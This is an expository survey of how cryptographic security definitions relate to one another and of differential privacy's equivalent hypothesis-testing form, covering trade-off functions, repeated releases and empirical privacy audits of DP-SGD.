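Goldreich also checked whether the order of choices matters elsewhere in the definition. Semantic security compares an eavesdropper with a second algorithm that doesn't see the ciphertext. The definition can require one such algorithm to work for every distribution and every function of the message, or allow a different algorithm for each. These two versions are equivalent, although the first looks much stronger. The order does matter when choosing the scheme and the distribution, as the all-zero counterexample shows.

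The definitions can also separate when the adversary has side information, meaning that it already knows something about the message. *Relation among simulator-based and comparison-based definitions of semantic security* (Watanabe and Shikata, 2003) shows that all the definitions it studies are equivalent without side information. With side information, the equivalence can fail, and no encryption scheme meets the strongest comparison-based definitions. A comparison-based definition measures how much better an adversary predicts a property of the encrypted message than the same property of an unrelated message. Side information could distort this measure, because an adversary who has been told the first bit of the encrypted message can simply repeat it. That answer is always right for the encrypted message and right half the time for an unrelated one, whatever the encryption scheme.

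### Attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted

So far the adversary has only eavesdropped. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, it can also submit ciphertexts and see what they decrypt to, as it might by sending them to a server and watching the server's reactions. In the strongest version, it can do this before and after it receives the *challenge*, the ciphertext it is trying to understand, but it may not submit the challenge itself.

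Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme fails against this attack because multiplying a ciphertext by y flips the encrypted bit. In the earlier example with N = 77 and y = 6, the number 4 is an encryption of 0, and multiplying it by 6 gives 24, an encryption of 1. An attacker whose challenge is 4 can submit 24, learn that it decrypts to 1, and conclude that the challenge encrypts 0.

The same weakness violates *non-malleability*, the requirement that an adversary can't turn a ciphertext into another ciphertext of a related message. Against eavesdroppers, non-malleability is stronger than indistinguishability. Under the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack the two are equivalent, because an attacker who can produce a related ciphertext can have it decrypted.

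For years, cryptographers assumed that semantic security and indistinguishability were still equivalent under chosen-ciphertext attacks. Watanabe, Shikata and Imai (2003) point out in *Equivalence between Semantic Security and Indistinguishability against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* that designers customarily proved indistinguishability and then claimed the strongest security for their schemes. Nobody had strictly verified that indistinguishability implied semantic security in this setting, so they supplied a proof. Goldreich had found one independently.

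The existing definition of semantic security assumed an eavesdropper, so it first had to be extended to the new attack. In the extended definition, the adversary chooses the message distribution after seeing the public key. Once it has the challenge, it names an efficiently computable function f and a value v, and it succeeds if f(m) = v. As a check that the extension was reasonable, the new definition was proved to imply Goldreich's in the eavesdropping case.

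Their proof introduces another definition, *non-dividability*. The adversary looks at the challenge and names a set Z of messages that it thinks contains the encrypted one. The scheme is secure if Z contains the encrypted message hardly more often than it contains an unrelated message from the same distribution. This restates semantic security, because knowing that f(m) = v is the same as knowing that m is in the set of messages that f maps to v.

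The step from there to a distinguisher is essentially the Dodis and Ruhl argument, with membership in Z replacing a correct prediction. The only new task is to answer the adversary's decryption requests. The distinguisher forwards them to its own decryption service, and the comparison algorithm in semantic security can answer them because it generates its own keys and so knows the secret key.

The equivalence therefore holds under chosen-ciphertext attacks, but it didn't settle which version of indistinguishability people meant. Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found four variants in the literature, which differ in how they forbid the adversary to submit the challenge ciphertext for decryption. The ban may apply only after the adversary has received the challenge, or to earlier requests as well. An adversary that breaks the ban may lose that run of the game, or the definition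 may consider only adversaries that never break it. The two variants that apply the ban only after the challenge are equivalent, and no other pair is. Rogaway and Zhang say in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (2018) that researchers were not always clear about which variant they intended.

A ban on asking for the challenge's decryption can matter even for requests made before the challenge exists, as a contrived scheme shows. The scheme is a secure one with an added secret message s, whose encryption is always the same published string c. The public key also contains the output of a one-way permutation on s, which lets a sender recognize s without revealing it. Before the challenge, an attacker submits c for decryption and learns s. It then names s and some other message as its pair, and if the challenge is c, it knows the message was s. If the ban covers only requests made after the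 challenge, this attack is allowed and wins every time. If the ban also covers earlier requests, the attacker has broken the rules whenever the challenge is c, so the attack gives it no advantage. That ban excludes a real attack, because someone who had c decrypted last week and sees c again today knows today's message.

Rogaway and Zhang give a general argument for banning decryption of the challenge only after the adversary has received it. They start with two games that have no ban. In one game the adversary receives an encryption of its message, and in the other it receives an encryption of equally many zeros. The adversary can win trivially by asking for the decryption of what it has just received. Rogaway and Zhang remove this win by using the scheme's correctness, the requirement that decryption recovers the message. The adversary receives no answer to a request if every correct scheme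 consistent with what it has already seen would give the same answer. This rule blocks requests to decrypt the challenge. It allows a request to decrypt the same ciphertext before the challenge, because correctness alone doesn't determine what that ciphertext decrypts to.

They prove that the resulting definition is equivalent to the two variants with the later ban. They argue that the other variants disallow wins that correctness doesn't make unavoidable. This is also an argument from agreement between definitions, but one of the definitions came from a general recipe. They applied the same recipe to authenticated encryption, where the receiver must detect forged messages, so they had less room to adjust the definition to get the desired result. They tried about half a dozen variations on the recipe and found all but one equivalent to the original under expected side conditions. They could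 neither prove nor disprove that the remaining one is equivalent.

*Revisiting (R)CCA Security* judges each chosen-ciphertext definition by a different standard, which is whether a scheme that meets it makes some benchmark application secure, such as confidential communication. A definition should be as weak as possible while still guaranteeing this, because an unnecessarily strong one can lead to slower schemes or stronger assumptions. Two equivalent definitions could therefore both be too strong.

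### When a key reveals a function of the message

In ordinary encryption, the holder of the secret key can read the whole message. *Functional encryption* allows keys that reveal only some function of the message. Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, give the example of a cloud service that stores encrypted images. If law enforcement asks the service to search the images for a particular face, the service needs a key that decrypts only the images containing that face.

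An indistinguishability definition for this setting lets the adversary collect keys and then choose two messages, but it must also require every function those keys reveal to have the same value on both messages. Without this rule, the adversary could apply a key to the challenge ciphertext and learn which message was encrypted, so no scheme would meet the definition.

Boneh and colleagues showed that a plainly bad scheme can meet this definition. Their example uses a one-way permutation π, which maps every message to a different output, is easy to compute, and is infeasible to invert. Powers modulo a large prime, from the previous section, can illustrate this. With the small prime 7, if π(x) is the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 7, π maps the numbers 1 to 6 to 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so no two have the same output.

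Let π be a permutation, and suppose the key should reveal only π(x). A good scheme encrypts π(x). A bad scheme encrypts x itself, gives the keyholder the ordinary decryption key, and trusts the keyholder to compute π(x) and discard x. An adversary that holds the key must choose two messages with the same value of π. Because π is a permutation, the two messages must be identical, so there is nothing to distinguish. An adversary without the key faces ordinary encryption. The bad scheme therefore meets the definition, even though every keyholder can read every message.

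A simulation-based definition rules this scheme out because it requires that a simulator given only π(x) be able to produce whatever a keyholder can produce from the ciphertext. In this scheme the keyholder can produce x, so the simulator would have to invert π. Boneh and colleagues concluded that the indistinguishability definition fails when an application relies on a function being hard to invert, because the only property of the function that affects the definition is which messages have the same output. They called this reading of the example subjective.

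Their simulation-based definition has the opposite problem, since it is impossible to meet in general. It cannot be met even for identity-based encryption, where senders encrypt to a string such as an email address and only the key for that string can decrypt. Practical identity-based schemes existed, with proofs of indistinguishability.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a key is 256 bits long, and somebody encrypts 296 random bits to one address. The attacker sees the ciphertext first and then requests the key. To imitate this, a simulator must produce a ciphertext before it receives the random bits, then produce a key that decrypts that ciphertext to exactly those bits. There are at most 2²⁵⁶ keys, each of which decrypts the ciphertext to one string, and there are 2²⁹⁶ possible strings, so the chance that a suitable key exists is at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

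The impossibility proof would fail if the simulator obtained the bits before making up the ciphertext. To prevent this, the attacker in the proof first requests the key for an address that it computes by hashing the public parameters and the ciphertext. The simulator has to make the same request first, and it can't compute the address until it has settled on a ciphertext. The impossibility disappears in the programmable random oracle model, a common idealization in which the simulator may choose the hash function's outputs as it goes along, though no actual hash function allows this.

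In that idealized model, Boneh and colleagues also partly reconciled the two definitions for schemes whose access rules are public, such as identity-based encryption with visible addresses. They proved that if a scheme has indistinguishable encryptions, then a modified version that masks the message with a hash of a random string meets the simulation-based definition. They call this result an equivalence, although the simulation-based guarantee is for the modified scheme rather than the original.

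The simulation-based definition can also be too weak. In *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, Barbosa and Farshim changed the one-way permutation example by giving the permutation a trapdoor, a secret that makes it easy to invert. The scheme's setup procedure generates the permutation and destroys the trapdoor. The scheme still encrypts x itself, so keyholders learn x when they should learn only π(x). But in the definition by Boneh and colleagues, the simulator runs the setup itself. It can keep the trapdoor and use it to recover x from π(x), matching what a real keyholder learns, so the scheme satisfies the definition.

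Adam O'Neill had independently proposed a simulation-based definition in which an honest party runs the setup, and the altered example doesn't meet it. Barbosa and Farshim found other schemes that do meet it but whose security is debatable. In one, the key contains the trapdoor, so the keyholder learns x even though the ciphertext reveals nothing beyond what the key and π(x) reveal together. The informal notion of security determines whether this makes the encryption insecure or only shows that the keys are badly designed. Barbosa and Farshim answered that question by writing a separate definition for the setup and the keys.

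Indistinguishability and simulation agree again if, given the function values a keyholder would learn, one can efficiently find some message that has those values. O'Neill, and later Barbosa and Farshim, considered functions with this property. A simulator can encrypt the substitute message, and indistinguishability ensures that the adversary won't notice. One-way permutations lack this property because only the original message has the right value, so finding it means inverting the permutation.

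Ordinary public-key encryption satisfies the condition trivially, because someone with the key learns the whole message and someone without it learns nothing that a substitute would have to match. Barbosa and Farshim extended the equivalence to every scheme in which each key reveals either all of the message or none of it, provided that keys the adversary requests after choosing the message distribution don't distinguish between its possible messages. For keys that test whether a certain product of two lists of numbers is zero, they found that the condition can fail, because finding a substitute message would solve a problem cryptographers believe is hard. They left open whether existing schemes of that kind meet their definition.

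Goldwasser and Micali's equivalence thus depended on a feature of ordinary encryption that nobody had reason to notice in 1984. In a setting without that feature, the same two ideas give definitions with different flaws.

### When the attacker corrupts some of the senders

Definitions can also separate when ordinary encryption faces an unusual attack. In a *selective opening attack*, many senders encrypt messages to one receiver. The attacker sees all the ciphertexts, then breaks into some of the senders' computers and learns their messages and the random choices they made when encrypting. The other messages should stay secret, apart from what the revealed ones imply about them.

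A simulation-based definition for this attack faces much the same obstacle as one for functional encryption. The simulator must produce ciphertexts before it knows any messages, then give random choices that would have encrypted the true messages to the opened ciphertexts. In an ordinary scheme it can't do this in general, because a ciphertext decrypts to only one message. Mihir Bellare, Rafael Dowsley, Brent Waters and Scott Yilek proved in 2012 that some schemes with indistinguishable encryptions fail such a definition, assuming that a standard kind of hash function exists.

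In an indistinguishability version, the attacker receives either the true unopened messages or fresh ones that fit what it has already learned, and must tell which it received. Florian Böhl, Dennis Hofheinz and Daniel Kraschewski, also in 2012, showed that neither version implies the other by constructing one scheme that meets only the simulation-based version and another that meets only the indistinguishability version.

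Hofheinz, Vanishree Rao and Daniel Wichs later showed that a scheme can have indistinguishable encryptions without meeting the indistinguishability version. Their counterexample is contrived and depends on strong assumptions. In their attack, someone splits a secret into shares, so that a certain number of shares reveals nothing about it, and encrypts each share separately. An attacker who opens exactly that many ciphertexts recovers the whole secret, so the failure is a real leak and not just the lack of a working simulator.

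### Seven definitions for deterministic encryption

Deterministic public-key encryption fails both semantic security and indistinguishability, as the previous section showed. People want it anyway because it makes encrypted databases fast to search. When equal records have equal ciphertexts, a database can keep the ciphertexts in sorted order and find one among a million in about 20 steps. With randomized encryption, the database has to check every ciphertext.

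Bellare and colleagues therefore studied what privacy is still possible. An attacker can always encrypt a guess and compare the result with the ciphertext, so they considered only messages that are hard to guess, meaning that no single message has more than a negligible probability. The ciphertext is a function of the message and the public key, so they required that the information the attacker tries to learn not depend on the public key. Since any deterministic scheme reveals which messages are equal, they also required the pattern of equal messages to be essentially fixed in advance.

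Within these limits they wrote six versions of semantic security. The attacker's target can be any function of the messages, any yes-or-no function, or only a yes-or-no function for which neither answer is nearly certain. For each target, one version compares the attacker with a simulator, and the other compares it with the same attacker given encryptions of unrelated messages. The seventh definition is a form of indistinguishability in which the attacker has to tell which of two distributions the encrypted messages came from. It uses distributions whose messages are hard to guess because two fixed messages would be too easy to tell apart.

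Seven definitions give 42 possible implications. Some are immediate, since a scheme that protects all functions also protects the yes-or-no ones. The remaining proofs complete a loop in which indistinguishability implies the weakest comparison-based definition, which implies the strongest. The strongest implies the simulation-based definitions, and the weakest of those implies indistinguishability, so all seven are equivalent. Bellare and colleagues thought it perhaps surprising that protecting balanced yes-or-no functions, which looks like the weakest requirement, was enough to protect every function.

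They wanted confidence that they had the "right" notion, and they wanted definitions that are easy to use. They achieved the second aim in the same paper, by using the equivalence between protecting yes-or-no functions and protecting all functions to prove a new scheme secure.

For the first aim, the seven definitions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Six of them belong to a grid designed by the same four people, and cryptographers who accepted one would probably have accepted those next to it. Only two of the ideas have separate histories. Bellare, Alexandra Boldyreva and O'Neill had proposed the strongest comparison-based definition when they introduced deterministic encryption. Bellare and colleagues adapted the other idea, indistinguishability for hard-to-guess messages, from work by Yevgeniy Dodis and Adam Smith on private-key encryption against adversaries with unlimited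 computing power. Earlier proofs in that setting did not yield all seven equivalences, partly because some of the reductions produced inefficient adversaries.

All seven definitions also place the same restrictions on messages, so their agreement can't show that the restrictions are right. Boldyreva, Serge Fehr and O'Neill worked at the same time with a narrower definition, which requires each message to be hard to guess even for someone who knows the others. It doesn't cover a database in which one record nearly determines the next, whereas the seven can. None of these definitions covers a column that holds only "yes" or "no", although an attacker can decrypt it by encrypting both words and comparing the results.

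## Differential privacy as a limit on every hypothesis test

Encryption hides a message from everyone without the key, but a census office publishes its tables for everyone, including readers who may try to work out what a particular household answered. Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on any one person's data. An equivalent form of the definition limits how well any statistical test on the output can distinguish two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The proof of equivalence takes only a few lines, so the two forms may not be separate ideas.

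### The definition

Organizations used to protect the people in a dataset mainly by deleting names and addresses. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, list later cases in which outsiders identified people in supposedly anonymous records, including AOL search logs and Netflix film ratings. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a condition on the algorithm that produces the output, rather than on the output itself.

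Call a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and publishes something a *mechanism*. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and only the mechanism is random. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one person's record can increase the probability of any set of outputs by at most about 10.5% of its original value.

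*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman. Suppose a census table counts the 52-year-old women in the data. The count is 523 with Jessie's record and would be 522 if a 60-year-old man's record replaced hers. Publishing the exact count would reveal her age to a reader who knew all the other records. If the mechanism adds random noise, either dataset can produce the output 523, and differential privacy limits how much more likely one dataset is to produce it than the other.

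Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning facts about people in general. A study that links smoking to cancer lets an insurer draw unwelcome conclusions about every smoker. But as Kifer and his co-authors point out, it can't have breached the privacy of a smoker born after the study ended.

Some authors define neighbours by replacing one record, as above, and others by adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε (with δ = 0) for adding and removing implies a guarantee of 2ε for replacing. The theorem below holds for either definition.

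Requiring a negligible difference between the two output distributions, as a cryptographer might expect the definition to do, would make the output useless. Replacing records one at a time turns any dataset of n people into any other in n steps. If each step changed the probabilities by an amount negligible in n, all the steps together would also change them by a negligible amount, and the output would be nearly the same whatever the data. So ε has to be large enough for the output to depend noticeably on the data.

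By contrast, δ should be tiny. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, note that a mechanism that publishes the whole record of one person chosen at random satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. With a million people in the data, each has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, but the mechanism exposes somebody every time it runs. In practice δ is usually far below 1/n.

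### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an observer sees the output and wants to know which of two neighbouring datasets, D₀ or D₁, it came from. The *null hypothesis* is that the dataset was D₀, and the *alternative* is that it was D₁. For Jessie, D₀ could be the data with her record replaced and D₁ the real data. A test is a set S of outputs. The observer rejects the null hypothesis if the output falls in S and keeps it otherwise.

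The test can go wrong in two ways. It gives a false alarm (a type I error) if the dataset was D₀ and the observer rejects it. It misses (a type II error) if the dataset was D₁ and the observer keeps D₀. The probabilities of these errors are

P_FA = Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] and P_MD = Pr[M(D₁) ∉ S].

The *detection rate* is 1 − P_MD. An observer who ignores the output and rejects at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 5%, so a useful test needs a detection rate above its false-alarm rate.

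The theorem is that M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if, for every neighbouring pair D₀ and D₁ and every set S,

P_FA + e^ε × P_MD ≥ 1 − δ, and

e^ε × P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose first that M is differentially private. Applying the definition to S, with D₁ on the left, gives

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ.

The left side is 1 − P_MD, and the probability on the right is P_FA. Rearranging gives the second inequality. The first comes from applying the definition to the complement of S, the outputs on which the observer keeps the null hypothesis, with D₀ on the left. The left side is then 1 − P_FA and the probability on the right is P_MD, so 1 − P_FA ≤ e^ε × P_MD + δ.

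For the converse, suppose that both inequalities hold for every pair and every S. Given any neighbouring D and D′ and any set S, consider the test with null hypothesis D′ and alternative D that rejects on S. For this test the second inequality is 1 − Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≥ 1 − δ, which rearranges to the definition.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, introduced the testing view and proved part of this theorem. They showed that when δ is 0, a test with false-alarm rate γ has a detection rate of at most γe^ε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, allowed δ to be positive and added the converse. They also plotted the two error rates against each other and described the region that satisfies both inequalities. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every test on every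 neighbouring pair has error rates inside this region.

### Why the observer's resources don't matter

The encryption definitions restricted the adversary to feasible computations. This theorem has no such restriction, because S can be any set of outputs, including one that no feasible algorithm could recognize. Any deterministic procedure that ends in "D₀" or "D₁" sorts the outputs into two sets, however much computation it uses. A randomized procedure's error rates are averages of the error rates of deterministic procedures. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so randomized tests obey the same limit.

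Side knowledge doesn't help the observer beat the limit either. The observer in the theorem already knows both datasets, and so knows every record except one, which has only two possible values. The observer also knows exactly how the mechanism works, except for the random choices it made this time. Any further knowledge could only help in choosing S, and the limit holds for every S. An observer may already have heard Jessie's age from a friend, but the theorem limits only what the output can add.

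### Randomized response

The simplest example, *randomized response*, is about forty years older than the definition. Warner published it in 1965 as a method for asking people embarrassing questions in surveys. *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (2013) credits him with introducing the classical notions of privacy that it connects to differential privacy. In the version that Cyffers describes, the respondent flips two coins. The respondent can, for example, answer truthfully if the first coin lands heads, and otherwise answer "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. Half the respondents then answer truthfully, and half of the rest give the true answer by chance, so the published answer is true three times in four.

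Let D₀ be the dataset in which the true answer is "no" and D₁ the one in which it is "yes". The published answer is "yes" with probability 1/4 under D₀ and 3/4 under D₁, and "no" with probability 3/4 under D₀ and 1/4 under D₁. Each answer is at most 3 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

Suppose the observer accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the second inequality, the detection rate is at most 3 × 5% = 15%. Rejecting on every "yes" would give a false-alarm rate of 25%, so the observer can instead reject on a "yes" with probability 1/5 and never on a "no". The false-alarm rate is then 1/4 × 1/5 = 5%, and the detection rate is 3/4 × 1/5 = 15%, which is the maximum the inequality allows.

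The table gives this cap for several values of ε, with δ = 0. The last column gives 1/(1 + e^ε), the lowest error rate a test can have if it makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate with 5% false alarms | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% | 26.9% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

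At ε = 0.1, the observer does barely better than rejecting at random. At ε = 8, the second inequality doesn't constrain the detection rate, since 2,981 × 5% is far above 100%, so the figure in the table comes from the first inequality. The guarantee still limits an observer who can tolerate very few false alarms. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the detection rate can't exceed 29.8%.

Values of ε like 8 are common in machine learning. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition benchmark, where private training reached only 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to get above 80%. Ordinary training exceeds 99%.

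Cyffers argues that large values of ε can be less alarming than they look. Suppose a survey asks for a favourite among 3,790 emoji, and the mechanism publishes the true answer three times in four and a random wrong one otherwise. The published answer is as reliable as in the yes-or-no survey, but ε is about 9.3 because any particular wrong emoji is so unlikely to appear. The testing form shows that this large ε reflects a real risk from observers who already know a lot. An observer who has narrowed the answer down to two emoji can reject the first whenever the second appears. This test detects the second 75% of the time and gives a false alarm only about once in 15,000 tries, whereas in the yes-or-no survey a 75% detection rate comes with a 25% false-alarm rate.

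### Trade-off functions

The pair (ε, δ) gives the same two straight-line limits for every mechanism that satisfies it. A *trade-off function* describes a particular pair of distributions more fully. For each α, it gives the lowest missed-detection rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test rejects D₀ for the outputs whose probability under D₁ is largest relative to their probability under D₀, and randomizes at the boundary if necessary.

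Solving the theorem's two inequalities for the missed-detection rate gives the trade-off function that corresponds to (ε, δ):

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}.

Dong and his co-authors proposed to let any trade-off function play this role. A mechanism is *f-differentially private* if, for every neighbouring pair, the trade-off function between its two output distributions is nowhere below f. The most important choice of f is the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, it is

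G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism that meets this limit satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy*. Telling whether Jessie's record is in the data is then at least as hard as telling which of the two normal distributions a single draw came from. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. They call μ = 3, where an observer can keep both error rates at 7%, basically non-private.

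Adding normally distributed noise to a number gives exactly this guarantee, where μ is the most that one record can change the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One record can change the count of 52-year-old women by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives μ = 0.5. If Jessie's record is replaced, the noisy count has mean 522 and exceeds 525.3 only 5% of the time. With her record, the mean is 523 and the count exceeds 525.3 about 12.6% of the time, which is the highest detection rate an observer can achieve with a 5% false alarm rate.

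Dong and his co-authors proved that this guarantee is equivalent to an infinite family of (ε, δ) pairs, one for each ε, and no single pair captures it. For μ = 0.5 the family includes roughly (1, 0.0068) and (2, 0.000009). The first pair alone implies only that the detection rate is at most 14.3%, a looser bound than 12.6%.

Converting in the other direction loses more. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) proves that every mechanism that satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 also satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 2Φ⁻¹(e^ε/(1 + e^ε)). For randomized response, this μ is about 1.35. At a 5% false alarm rate, the Gaussian curve allows a detection rate of up to 38%, but the true limit is 15%.

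### Blackwell's theorem and repeated releases

A trade-off function reduces two distributions, however complicated their outputs, to one curve. A theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s shows that this reduction loses nothing that matters for telling the two apart. If one mechanism's trade-off function is nowhere above another's on the same pair of datasets, tests on the first mechanism are always at least as good as tests on the second. The theorem says that some randomized procedure then turns the first mechanism's output into the second's without knowing which dataset was used.

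The converse is easier. Processing an output can't make the datasets easier to distinguish, because the observer could have done the same processing as part of the test.

The best tests on randomized response reach the cap for ε = ln 3 at every false-alarm rate. By Blackwell's theorem, for any given neighbouring pair, someone could imitate any other mechanism with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0 by processing a single randomized answer. An observer therefore learns no more from such a mechanism than from randomized response.

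Kairouz and colleagues used this idea to determine how quickly privacy is lost as an organization publishes several outputs about the same people. The simple rule is to add the values of ε. If a respondent gives two independent randomized answers to the same question, the rule gives ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, which would allow a detection rate of up to 91.7% at a 25% false-alarm rate. But two "yes" answers have probability 1/16 under D₀ and 9/16 under D₁, while one answer of each kind has probability 6/16 under both and so doesn't help distinguish them. The best test at that false-alarm rate rejects D₀ whenever both answers are "yes" and half the time when they differ. Its detection rate is 9/16 + 3/16 = 75%, the same as with a single answer.

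Here their exact formula guarantees both ε = ln 9 with δ = 0 and ε = 0 with δ = 1/2. The second guarantee caps the detection rate at 25% + 50% = 75%. By Blackwell's theorem, the same limits apply to any two releases with ε = ln 3. Dong and his co-authors stress that, in general, no single pair (ε, δ) describes the result of several releases exactly, which is why they call the original definition "mis-parameterized".

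### Audits

The testing form also lets someone measure privacy by attacking a mechanism. Rearranging the second inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

A proof about a mechanism gives an upper bound on its ε. Any test gives a lower bound, and if that bound exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. This happens in practice because programmers add too little noise or sample the data incorrectly.

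Most audits examine *DP-SGD*, the standard method of training a neural network privately. At each step, it limits how much any one training example can change the network and then adds normally distributed noise. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra example, the *canary*, often a mislabelled or unusual image. The auditor then trains many networks with the canary and many without it, and gives each network a score, such as how well it predicts the canary's label. The test guesses that a network saw the canary if its score is above a threshold. The auditor counts the wrong guesses to estimate the two error rates.

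Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 networks with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the test flags 600 of the first group and 20 of the second. With a negligible δ, the formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4. These counts could be partly due to chance, so the auditor replaces 60% with a cautious lower estimate of about 57% and 2% with a cautious upper estimate of about 3%, which reduces the bound to about 2.9. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, this would be strong evidence of a mistake.

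Dorseuil and his co-authors found that many published audits overstated their bounds. The auditors tried several thresholds and reported the one that gave the highest bound, as though they had chosen it beforehand. The more thresholds they tried, the more likely it was that one would give a high bound by chance. Without correction, the reported bounds exceeded the true limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% smaller. Auditors can correct the problem by choosing the threshold using some of the networks and estimating the error rates on the rest. They can also divide the permitted chance of error among the thresholds, so that 5% spread over 20 thresholds leaves 0.25% for each.

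Training thousands of networks takes a lot of compute. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reviews a method that needs only one training run. The auditor includes or omits each of many canaries at random, then counts how many guesses about which were included are right. Some of these audits use trade-off functions to check the whole curve instead of a single (ε, δ). According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), bounds from many runs approach the true ε if the auditor has chosen the right datasets, but bounds from one run seem to stay below it for some algorithms. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an analysis based on trade-off functions and report tight results from one run for several kinds of private algorithm. Part of the earlier shortfall may therefore have come from the analysis rather than from the single run.

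An audit's result also depends on the choice of canary. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes tests on a language model trained with so little noise that it performed about as well as one trained without any. Only canaries generated by another language model gave a detection rate above 75% at a 25% false-alarm rate. These are the error rates of randomized response, so the attack shows that ε is at least about 1.1, or μ at least 1.35 in Gaussian terms, before allowing for sampling error. The proved upper bound pessimistically assumes that every training step used the example. Assuming five uses instead gives a more realistic bound of μ ≈ 572, but this is still too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the audit found a leak whose full size remains almost entirely unknown.

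For DP-SGD with more noise, the two bounds can be much closer. Modi and her co-authors report that the best audits certify values within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. They then added a filter that removes suspicious examples during training, and proved the same upper bound for the filtered method. Existing audits of the filtered method gave values near 0, at least for attackers who can plant an image and see only the final network. Either the filtered method is much more private than its proof shows, or nobody has yet designed the right attack. The theorem doesn't settle which is true, because differential privacy limits every possible test and an audit tries only some of them.

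### How much of the agreement is restatement

The length of a proof is a poor guide to whether an equivalence is trivial, as perfect secrecy showed. This proof is short because the original definition already applies to every set of outputs, and a test is a set of outputs. The proof only renames one probability as a false-alarm rate and another as one minus a missed-detection rate. The equivalence is therefore close to a mere rewording, like the one between the two formulas for an adversary's advantage.

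The history suggests the same. Wasserman and Zhou offered their result as an explanation of the definition they had taken from computer scientists, not as a rival to it. According to Su's *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), the inventors of differential privacy began with the problem of deciding which of two neighbouring datasets is the real one. Sarwate and his co-authors use the two error inequalities as the definition.

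The agreement between the two forms cannot reveal a flaw they share. A mechanism that publishes the record of one person chosen at random satisfies both with δ = 1/n, so someone who worried about that mechanism would have to object to both forms. Both would also be wrong if one person's record were the wrong thing to vary, for example because a family's records reveal one another.

A statistician starting from tests might well have written a different definition, perhaps requiring only that the two error rates add up to nearly 1 (the case ε = 0) or using a Gaussian curve to limit them. Dong and his co-authors did start from tests, and they arrived at a more general definition and a criticism of the old parameters. Their work supports comparing neighbouring datasets by how well an observer can tell them apart, but not (ε, δ) as the best way of setting the limit.

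But not every privacy definition has an equivalent testing form. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) studies definitions that limit some measure of the distance between the two output distributions. It proves that such a definition has a testing form only if the distance can always be recovered by reducing the outputs to two categories, "reject" and "keep". The measure behind (ε, δ) has this property, but the one behind Rényi differential privacy, a popular variant that averages powers of the probability ratio over all outputs, does not. The theorem therefore establishes a property of the original definition that a closely related one lacks.

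Su makes the more ambitious claim that differential privacy is fundamentally a "pure statistical concept". He starts from two axioms. The first is that a privacy definition should use hypothesis testing, through some measure of the difference between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. The second is that processing an output must never make it count as less private. He concludes that any such measure depends on the two distributions only through their trade-off function. The proof uses Blackwell's theorem, which implies that if two pairs of distributions have the same trade-off function, each can be turned into the other by processing. By the second axiom, neither pair can then count as less private than the other.

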